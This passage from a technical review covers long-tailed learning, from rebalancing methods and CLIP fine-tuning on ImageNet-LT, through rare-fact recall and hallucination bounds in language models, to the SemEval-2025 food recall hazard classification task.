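The correction also assumes that the outputs are accurate probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier in the example had given the same picture 0.999 and 0.001, dividing by the shares would have raised B to only 0.09, and the classifier would still have chosen A. Tuning τ can help. On CIFAR-10-LT, a small benchmark with ten classes, the best τ cut Menon and colleagues' balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%, but on ImageNet-LT it made almost no difference. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the model's bias towards common classes from the trained model's outputs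 rather than from label counts. This added 0.2 to 1.5 points to six existing methods on ImageNet-LT.

The correction increases the number of errors if the classes are as unbalanced in use as they were in training. If a classifier with accurate probabilities gives each of 100 pictures a 0.70 chance of showing class A and 0.30 of showing class B, about 70 of them show A. The adjusted rule labels all 100 as B, so it gets about 70 wrong, compared with about 30 without the correction.

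### Resampling, class weights and focal loss

Other remedies change the training itself. Resampling draws a picture from class j with probability proportional to n_j^q, where n_j is the number of pictures in that class. At q = 1 every picture is equally likely, so the largest class in ImageNet-LT comes up 256 times as often as the smallest. At q = ½ it comes up 16 times as often, and at q = 0 all classes come up equally often. But with q = 0, the network trains on each of the five pictures in the smallest class about 2,000 times over 90 passes through the data, and can memorize them.

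Class weights multiply the loss on each picture, typically by 1 ÷ π_y, so that a mistake on a rare class counts for more. Menon and colleagues point out that this has little effect once a network fits all its training pictures, because the loss on the rare ones is then close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied.

Focal loss multiplies the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. This emphasizes hard images, whether or not they are rare. Liu and colleagues tested focal loss on ImageNet-LT together with class-balanced batches, so their results don't isolate its effect. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) tested it without such batches on three sets of medical images, and average accuracy per class was slightly lower than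 with ordinary cross-entropy on all three.

Combining corrections for label imbalance can favor rare classes too much. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT of 18.2% with class-balanced resampling, 26.1% with logit adjustment and 31.4% with both. But many-shot accuracy fell from more than 62% with either method alone to below 49% with both, and overall accuracy was also lowest with both.

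### Retraining only the last layer

These methods do not show whether unbalanced data harms the features a network learns or only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. To test this, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, reset that layer to random weights and trained it for ten more passes through the data with class-balanced sampling. The table compares the accuracy (in percent) of this method with that of resampling throughout training, both using ResNeXt-50.

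| Training method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (q = 1) | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Square-root sampling (q = ½) | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Class-balanced sampling (q = 0) | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual shift from q = 1 to q = 0 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, then last layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

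Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy by 19.3 points on few-shot classes and lowered it by 4.4 on many-shot classes. When Kang and colleagues instead retrained the whole network in the second stage, overall accuracy was lower than with last-layer retraining, at 46.3%, or 48.8% with smaller training steps. So the features were better than the original classifier's results suggested, and much of the poor performance on few-shot classes came from the last layer.

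They also found a symptom of the damage in the last layer, which holds one vector of weights for each class. These vectors were longer for common classes, which inflated their scores. Shortening the long vectors brought overall accuracy to 49.4% without retraining. Menon and colleagues later showed that this method depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, which is very widely used, the lengths did not increase with class size, so this method had nothing to correct.

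Even after retraining, few-shot classes trailed many-shot ones by 34.5 points. Adjusting the last layer cannot add the variety missing from a class with only five images.

### RIDE and the instability of rare classes

If a class has only five training pictures, a different five could have produced a quite different classifier. Wang, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts*, measured this instability by training 20 models per method, each on a fresh long-tailed sample of the CIFAR-100 image collection. They defined bias as the share of test pictures for which the 20 models' most frequent prediction was wrong, and variance as how often a single model's prediction differed from the most frequent one. On few-shot classes, ordinary training had a bias of 0.94 and a variance of 0.57. Retraining the last layer cut the bias to 0.76 but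 raised the variance to 0.61.

RIDE reduces both bias and variance by averaging several classifiers, called experts, which share the early layers of one network but have separate, slimmer later layers. Each expert has its own classification loss, and an extra term rewards disagreement between experts, especially on rare classes. For each picture, a small router either accepts the first expert's answer or runs another expert. On CIFAR-100-LT, the router used only one expert for more than half of the many-shot pictures, but sent over 76% of the few-shot pictures to at least one more. Combined with a loss that enforces larger margins for rare classes, RIDE had a few-shot bias of 0.74 and a variance of 0.52.

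Most of RIDE's gain seems to come from plain averaging. On CIFAR-100-LT, going from one classifier to four raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.3%, while separate losses added 1.5 points and the disagreement term added 0.9. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021), which introduced a rival ensemble called SADE, reports that the disagreement term does not make RIDE's experts visibly different. Averaging is not guaranteed to help with rare classes, since a majority can outvote the one member that recognises a rare class.

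### Why full fine-tuning damages rare classes

All the models so far were trained only on the unbalanced images. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead started from CLIP and compared ways of adapting it. The table compares their results on ImageNet-LT with those of earlier models. LiVT has the same network design (ViT-B/16) as their CLIP model but used no outside training data.

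| Model | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No outside data** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 64.0 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 58.8 | 44.0 | 26.1 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-50, RIDE with four experts | 66.2 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 55.4 |
| LiVT | 73.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| **Pretrained CLIP** | | | | |
| Zero-shot | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
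| New classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Light fine-tuning (LIFT) | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Menon and colleagues' uncorrected ResNet-50 scored five points higher than the one in the table, which is more than their correction added. The differences between the CLIP rows are more reliable because one team ran them all.

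Full fine-tuning and training only a new classifier both score 74.4% overall, but full fine-tuning is 14.2 points worse on few-shot classes. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this difference, even though the test set is balanced.

Full fine-tuning did this damage even though Shi and colleagues trained with the logit-adjusted loss. They argue that logit adjustment corrects for how many pictures a class has, but assumes that the class's training and test pictures have the same distribution. When every weight in the network can change, the network fits the few pictures of a rare class so closely that this assumption fails. The features of new pictures then fall in regions that the classifier does not associate with the class. In the notation used earlier, the full correction for class j is log π_j + log ζ_j, where ζ_j is P(x | j) among training pictures divided by P(x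 | j) among test pictures. Logit adjustment treats ζ_j as 1, and five pictures are far too few to estimate it. The researchers also measured CLIP's features and found a mismatch between training and test pictures of few-shot classes after full fine-tuning, but not after light fine-tuning.

LIFT therefore freezes CLIP's image network and trains only a new classifier and small modules inserted into the network. The modules have 0.62 million weights in total, less than 1% of the network's size. The choice of which weights to train makes little difference. When the researchers trained a small, arbitrarily chosen fraction of CLIP's own weights, few-shot accuracy was still 72.2%.

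LIFT's other components matter as much as its light fine-tuning. A new classifier on frozen CLIP features, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, scored only 13.8% on few-shot classes, although CLIP can score 67.7% given only the class names. Adding the small modules raised few-shot accuracy to 33.7%. The logit-adjusted loss raised it further to 61.7%, while many-shot accuracy dropped from 84.7% to 79.7%. Starting the classifier from CLIP's text vectors for the class names, instead of random weights, brought few-shot accuracy to 71.5%, and averaging the outputs over several crops of each picture brought it to 73.4%.

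### How much of the gain is pretraining

Compared with zero-shot CLIP, LIFT gains 12.1 points on many-shot classes and 5.7 on few-shot ones, which widens the gap between them from 1.5 points to 7.9. Most of LIFT's accuracy on few-shot classes was present before fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) objects to comparing CLIP-based methods with models trained from scratch, because CLIP has already seen many examples of the tail classes. The thesis also describes CLIP's pretraining data as balanced, which is wrong, because the log-linear trend in the previous section depends on very uneven concept counts. The objection still holds for ImageNet-LT, where ordinary objects are rare only because pictures of them were deleted. The benchmark shows that a developer can do well with five labelled pictures of an object that is common on the web, but it doesn't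 test objects that are rare there too.

iNaturalist 2018 has 8,142 species, some with as few as two training pictures, and zero-shot CLIP does poorly at naming them. LIFT reaches 80.4%, but its lead over LiVT is only 4.3 points, compared with 17.4 on ImageNet-LT. LIFT does better on few-shot species (82.2%) than on many-shot ones (74.0%), so the number of labelled pictures is not the main difficulty there. On NIH-Chest, a set of chest X-rays, Chen and Su found that lightly fine-tuned CLIP did worse than a small network trained from scratch. With logit adjustment, CLIP's average accuracy per class was 20.8%, against 24.6% for the small network. CLIP did help on photographs of skin lesions and, slightly, on images of blood cells.

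### Follow-up studies from 2025 and 2026

The best accuracy on ImageNet-LT for a CLIP model of this size has risen only slightly. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) reached the same 78.3% overall and 73.4% on few-shot classes with 5 passes through the data instead of 10, on a single consumer graphics card. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports a further gain of 0.5 points overall and 1.4 on few-shot classes.

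Light fine-tuning also does better on images with several labels each. In *Unleashing the Power of Vision-Language Models for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Visual Recognition* (2025), it beat full fine-tuning on tail classes by 2.9 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. Corrections for models trained from scratch can still be improved, as *BAPE* (2025) beat logit adjustment by up to 5.7 points on ImageNet-LT's tail classes.

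Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, propose another reason why a handful of pictures is not enough. If all the training pictures of speedboats show open sea, a network can learn to recognise the sea instead of the boats. They trained one network on the balanced CIFAR-100 and another on a long-tailed version, then compared heat maps of the regions that supported the correct class. The maps were very similar for common classes but much less similar for rare ones. The second network therefore relied on different regions for rare classes, although the comparison does not show that those regions were always background. Their method trains the network to make its heat maps for rare classes resemble those for similar-looking common classes, and it improved several existing methods.

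### What a balanced test set leaves out

Classes that are rare in training are also rare in most uses, so a balanced test set hides how much overall accuracy a model loses by favouring them. Chen and Su kept the natural mix of classes in their test sets. The table gives their results for CLIP with light fine-tuning, in percent.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy, ordinary loss | Overall accuracy, logit-adjusted | Average per class, ordinary loss | Average per class, logit-adjusted |
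|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 39.7 | 19.7 | 11.1 | 20.8 |
| Skin lesions | 79.9 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Blood cells | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 98.2 |

On the chest X-rays, logit adjustment raised accuracy on few-shot findings from zero to 11.3% and on medium-shot findings from 1.3% to 35.6%. It also halved both overall accuracy and accuracy on the common findings, which fell from 31.9% to 15.6%.

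Which classifier is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the earlier example with shares of 99% and 1%, the adjusted rule picks class B whenever its probability exceeds 1%. That minimises expected harm only if missing a B is 99 times as bad as wrongly reporting one. This ratio comes from the class counts and would match the real ratio of harms only by coincidence. The real ratio may be higher for a dangerous tumour, and is probably close to 1 for a night snake in a photo archive.

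A developer who knows how common each class will be in use can correct for that instead. If ρ_y is the prevalence of class y in use, the most probable class is the one that maximises f_y(x) − log π_y + log ρ_y. If class B made up 10% of cases in a specialist clinic, its output of 0.30 would become 0.825. If prevalence in use equals the share in training, the two logarithms cancel and the ordinary classifier is already the most accurate. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) cites experiments that support this. When prevalence is unknown, one option is SADE. According to *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), it trains separate experts for long-tailed, balanced and reversed class mixes, then weights them at test time without labels.

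Fifty test images per class are enough to compare methods across a group of classes, but by the rule of three, a model that classifies all 50 images of one class correctly could still have a true miss rate of 6% on that class.

The usual test, which produced all the accuracy figures in the tables above, also leaves out pictures from outside the 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues included such pictures in their original benchmark because a system in use has to notice unfamiliar things as well as recognise rare ones.

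## Language models and facts that are rarely written down

Facts can be rare in pretraining data, just as pictures of night snakes can. If only a handful of documents give a minor poet's birthplace, a language model has few chances to learn it. Text is easier to search than images, so researchers can count the documents that contain a fact and, at some expense, remove them.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

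Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many pretraining documents a model could have learned the answer from for each of thousands of questions. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence, because texts that mention two things together often state how they are related. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing a phrase refers to. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

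The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The match counts are therefore rough, but simpler counts predicted accuracy less well. Among questions with fewer than five matches, the number of documents that mention only the subject of the question (such as Dante) or only the answer (such as Florence) did not predict accuracy.

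BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), correctly answered 25% of questions in the trivia collection TriviaQA when there were about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, a rate similar to that of the smaller CLIP models.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder by looking at human answers to Natural Questions, another standard set. The annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. So these questions are not harder to answer from a text, although the facts could still be harder to memorise.

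### The removal experiment

To test causation more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that originally had few, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly either.

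Both models faced the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the drop. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the researchers compared the two only on the affected questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The researchers also removed documents about common facts but didn't add any about rare ones, which is what a developer would want to do.

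Kandpal and colleagues doubted that developers could easily find more documents covering rare facts. They counted the documents relevant to each question in five separately built text collections. The counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. Larger models did not look like a practical solution either. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating that trend, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵.) The extrapolation assumes that developers would keep training models as they trained BLOOM.

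### When retrieval helps

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of rarity that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality.

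The researchers then gave the models one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph with each question. For GPT-3, this corrected wrong answers to 17% of all questions but turned right answers into wrong ones for another 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 newly got right, but for only 14% of those it newly got wrong. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it. On popular subjects, GPT-3's memory was often more reliable than the retrieved paragraph. Retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold raised GPT-3's best score to 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all subjects alike.

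Kandpal and colleagues found that models given the right paragraph were more accurate on rare facts than on common ones, reversing the usual trend. Finding that paragraph is still difficult, and the keyword search they tested was slightly less successful for rare facts.

### Feldman's argument for memorising single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to memorise single examples, such as a fact that appears only once in the training data, to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

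Feldman's argument is about classification. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and most rare. One subpopulation might be photographs of a single bird species taken from the same angle. He assumes that the learner often can't work out a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it, and doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is. He also assumes that learning one example helps the learner classify others from the same subpopulation.

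Suppose a training set of n examples contains exactly one from some subpopulation. That subpopulation may be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, or it may make up about 1/n of all cases. One example isn't enough to tell which. If the learner ignores the example and the subpopulation does make up about 1/n of cases, the learner will keep making errors on it. A long-tailed distribution has so many subpopulations with frequency near 1/n that these errors add up.

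In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. A learner that fits none of them therefore has about 7 percentage points more error than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15% with ten classes. (Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 gives 8 points, but some guesses will be right.)

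Feldman counts an example's label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Methods that limit memorisation, such as model compression and some privacy protections, should therefore reduce accuracy most for rare groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

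### The once-seen-facts bound

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of why language models invent facts, in which single examples also play a part. The theory covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible ones, and the answer to one question gives no information about any other. The theory assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, though it may answer some questions with "I don't know", and that the model later faces questions with the same frequencies as in training. The result applies to a base model, which has finished pretraining but not the further training that turns it into an assistant.

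Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. Let k be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold. It is the difference between the share of training examples and the share of the model's own outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/k. Standard pretraining tends to make this difference small.

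Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then 2/k is about 0.005 and the third term is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model (δ = 0) therefore gets at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18% of birthdays wrong. The bound is much weaker for small datasets. With a million statements it falls below 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

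The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements repeat the birthdays of 4 million celebrities 20 times each, then 83% of the people appear only once, but s is still 20%.

A model could memorise the birthdays of all the people who appear once, so the errors need not be about them. The share of once-seen statements matters because it estimates how often future questions will be about someone who never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. When asked about such a person, a calibrated model gives a date because it has learned only that texts usually do, and it is right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about s, so on large datasets the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

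In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the rate at which models invented facts rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved the rate of invented facts.

### What abstaining changes

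A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model matches its training text very poorly and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider errors on arbitrary facts unavoidable only for calibrated base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that persist in finished assistants to the way benchmarks are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

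Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't add any right ones. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, simulated abstention with Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, on about 734,000 questions in Arabic about Arab culture. Without abstention, the model answered 8.5% of the questions correctly and 90.3% incorrectly. When it answered only those questions it had got right in a first trial, it answered 6.9% correctly and 1.6% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. This is a best case, because the simulation checked the trial answers against the answer key, which a system in use could not do.

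A filter can work without an answer key. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model could answer correctly, based on the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. On a balanced sample of known and completely unknown facts, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.92.

### Obscure facts in newer models

BLOOM and GPT-3 are long out of date, and newer models can recall far more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models without search on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Questions in the hardest tiers cover details such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. On the most obscure tier, the best models scored only 22 to 28%, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. However,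 that tier is hard by design, since it consists of questions Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed.

Larger models still score much higher. Among 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li counted refusals as failures, so the scores may understate the knowledge of models that refuse often. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 as it refused more often.

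How much has been written about a subject also matters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Among 16 models of similar design, model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references.

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The table shows their results for Gemini 3 Pro, with popularity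 measured by page views.

| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without reasoning, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled with reasoning, of those stored | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

So most of this model's gap comes from failures of recall. Part of the problem may be how models generate text. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling methods discard improbable words, and the right answer to an obscure question may be among them.

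Aijaz and colleagues found far less knowledge in five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They tested 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each one eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's answers about it were right. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. The automatic grading was somewhat too strict, but not by enough to change the overall result. The models largely lacked the same facts, so an ensemble would probably still fail on most of them.

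The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller models on more obscure material. They also never showed a model the original passage, so some of the facts they count as missing may be stored but hard to recall. They consider this unlikely because, for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts contained the right answer. But *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models failed to produce stored facts even after many more attempts.

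Gekhman and colleagues also investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy was 26.2% with this filler and 20.6% without reasoning, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation. Much of the rest comes from recalling related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. If the model invents these facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

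Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model may never have learned. In Li's tests, it added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure tier. Aijaz and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high. The model produced about 20 times as much reasoning, but the share of Arabic facts it recalled rose by only 4.6 points.

The models in these 2026 tests could not search, although many assistants now can. Aijaz and colleagues calculate that Gemma-4-12B would reach 87% if retrieval always supplied what the model lacked. Models that can run several searches and read whole pages probably do much better on obscure facts than GPT-3 did with one paragraph, but they still depend on someone having written the fact down where a search can find it.

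### From recalling facts to recognising categories

Feldman's argument is about classification, so it applies directly to rare categories. It also shows why a category's overall recall can be misleading. Pedestrians are common in driving data but are rarely lying on the road, so a system could find nearly all pedestrians while missing most of those lying down.

Turing's estimate also applies to incident logs. If 3% of the cases in a log are the only one of their kind, about 3% of future cases will be of kinds the log doesn't contain, provided the mix of cases stays the same. Rebalancing the log can't help with those cases, because the log has no examples of them to repeat.

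The bound of Kalai and colleagues does not apply to categories in the same way, because it requires answers that follow no pattern. Nobody can infer a birthday from other people's birthdays, but a model that has never seen a picture of a certain heron may recognise it from pictures of other herons and a written description. However, storing a single example is less useful for a category than for a fact, because one sentence can state a birthday completely, while one picture shows a bird in only one pose and one light.

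Choosing from a list of categories can be easier than recalling a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74.0% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the original ones for any of the 13 models. A classifier with a fixed list of categories may likewise use knowledge that a model would not produce unprompted, as long as the rare category is on the list.

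Retrieval, however, is harder for categories than for facts. A question about Dante's birthplace contains the name to search for, but a search to identify an unfamiliar snake in a photograph has to start from the snake's appearance. Abstaining also helps less. A chatbot that can't answer a question about a birthday can say so with little harm, but if a hazard detector gives no answer, someone else has to check the case or the hazard goes unnoticed.

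## Classifying hazards in food recall notices

When a company recalls a food, an official agency usually publishes a notice that names the product and the reason. A few reasons, such as salmonella and undeclared milk, account for a large share of the notices, and many others appear only a handful of times. These less common hazards are rare in the labelled data, and probably among actual recalls, but they are not always rare in pretraining data. For example, dioxins seldom cause a recall, but people have written a lot about them.

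In 2025, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a task on classifying food recall notices automatically. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, gives the official ranking of the 27 teams that described their systems in a paper.

### The task and its score

The dataset has 6,644 notices in English, mostly from the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Two food experts assessed each one. Teams got 5,082 notices for training and 565 for validation, and the organisers ranked the teams on the other 997.

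The coarse task was to choose one of 10 hazard categories, such as "allergens" or "foreign bodies", and one of 22 product categories. The fine-grained task was to name the exact hazard and product. The competition data has 128 hazards, according to SemEval's page for the task, and 1,142 products, according to *BrightCookies at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Papadopoulou, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025). The 261 hazards and 1,256 products listed in the organisers' paper are for the multilingual collection of 7,546 notices from which the English ones come.

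Most of these classes are tiny. The most common product has 185 training notices, but the median product has two, and three quarters have at most four. Hazard classes are larger, with a median of 8.5 notices and a maximum of 665. Another 120 products do not appear in the training notices, so a classifier that can choose only among labels it has trained on will misclassify every notice about them.

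The score is the average of two macro F1 figures:

score = ½ × (macro F1 on hazards + macro F1 on products, where the hazard is right).

A system that gets every hazard right and every product wrong scores 0.5, and one that gets every hazard wrong scores zero. The product half of the score excludes notices whose hazard the system got wrong, rather than counting them as product errors, so two systems' product scores may cover different notices.

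### Word counts against BERT

The organisers published scores for two baselines that used only the titles of the notices. On the fine-grained task, logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 0.183, and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, scored 0.165. On the coarse task, BERT scored 0.667 and logistic regression scored 0.498.

The weighting is called TF-IDF, for "term frequency – inverse document frequency". In its simplest form, the weight of word w in notice d is

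tf(w, d) × ln(N ÷ df(w)),

where tf(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in that notice, N is the number of notices and df(w) is the number that contain the word. Among 5,082 notices, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of zero, and one that appears in just five has a weight of ln(5,082 ÷ 5) ≈ 6.9 per occurrence. Logistic regression learns one number for each pair of word and class, adds up the weighted words for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

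A word-counting model works well for rare hazards with distinctive names. If "dioxins" occurs in three training notices that all have the same label, those three may be enough for the model to learn the link. BERT has 110 million weights, and fine-tuning adds a new last layer that starts from random values. Two or three examples of a class, among thousands of others, hardly change that layer. The typical hazard category in the coarse task has about 210 examples, enough for BERT's pretraining to become an advantage. BERT has learned from other text that almonds and cashews are alike, while a word-counting model treats the two words as unrelated.

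A lead of 0.018 is small, though, and tuning changed both scores by much more. The table shows the baselines together with the results of Papadopoulou and colleagues on the same fine-grained test.

| Input and settings | Logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, organisers' baselines | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| Titles, tuned | 0.359 | 0.284 |
| Full text, tuned | 0.368 | 0.382 |

The tuned comparison somewhat favours logistic regression, because Papadopoulou and colleagues gave rare classes extra weight in that model but not in BERT. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, scored 0.485 on the full text without any correction for rare classes. On this task, logistic regression on word counts therefore beat a weak pretrained model that had little text to work from, but lost its advantage when the pretrained model was better and had more text.

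*CICLe* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared the methods on common and rare classes separately, using the titles of all 7,546 notices. It put the most common classes in one group and the rarest in another, each with about a third of the notices. The common group had 3 hazards and the rare group had 248. The table gives macro F1 for classes with at least four training examples. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, and the support vector machine is another older classifier that used the same word weights as logistic regression.

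| Method | Common hazards | Rare hazards | Common products | Rare products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

RoBERTa did slightly better on common hazards and worse on rare ones, as one would expect if it needs more examples per class. But the support vector machine, a simpler model, did far worse than RoBERTa on the rare classes, so simplicity alone doesn't make a model reliable on them.

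GPT-3.5, a much larger language model, did better on rare classes in the coarse task. Randl and colleagues gave it two example notices for each of the 22 product categories, with no fine-tuning. It scored 0.73 on the rare categories, compared with 0.59 for the support vector machine, 0.49 for logistic regression and 0.26 for RoBERTa. Two examples may be enough for a model whose training already covered foods such as honey, since it only has to learn how the labels divide foods up.

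All the title-only scores have a ceiling, because the experts labelled the notices from the full text. One notice is headed "Recall Notification: FSIS-024-94", and only its text mentions smoked chicken sausage and listeria. Randl and colleagues found that 13.1% of titles in the larger collection contained no word pointing to the right hazard category. Most of the leading teams used titles and full text together, so their lead over the baselines comes partly from the extra text.

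### The leading systems

Team Anastasia won the coarse task. *Anastasia at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Le, Ngo and Dang, 2025) describes a weighted ensemble of RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, two larger relatives of BERT. The team trained the models with focal loss, which emphasises hard examples, and added synthetic notices for rare categories.

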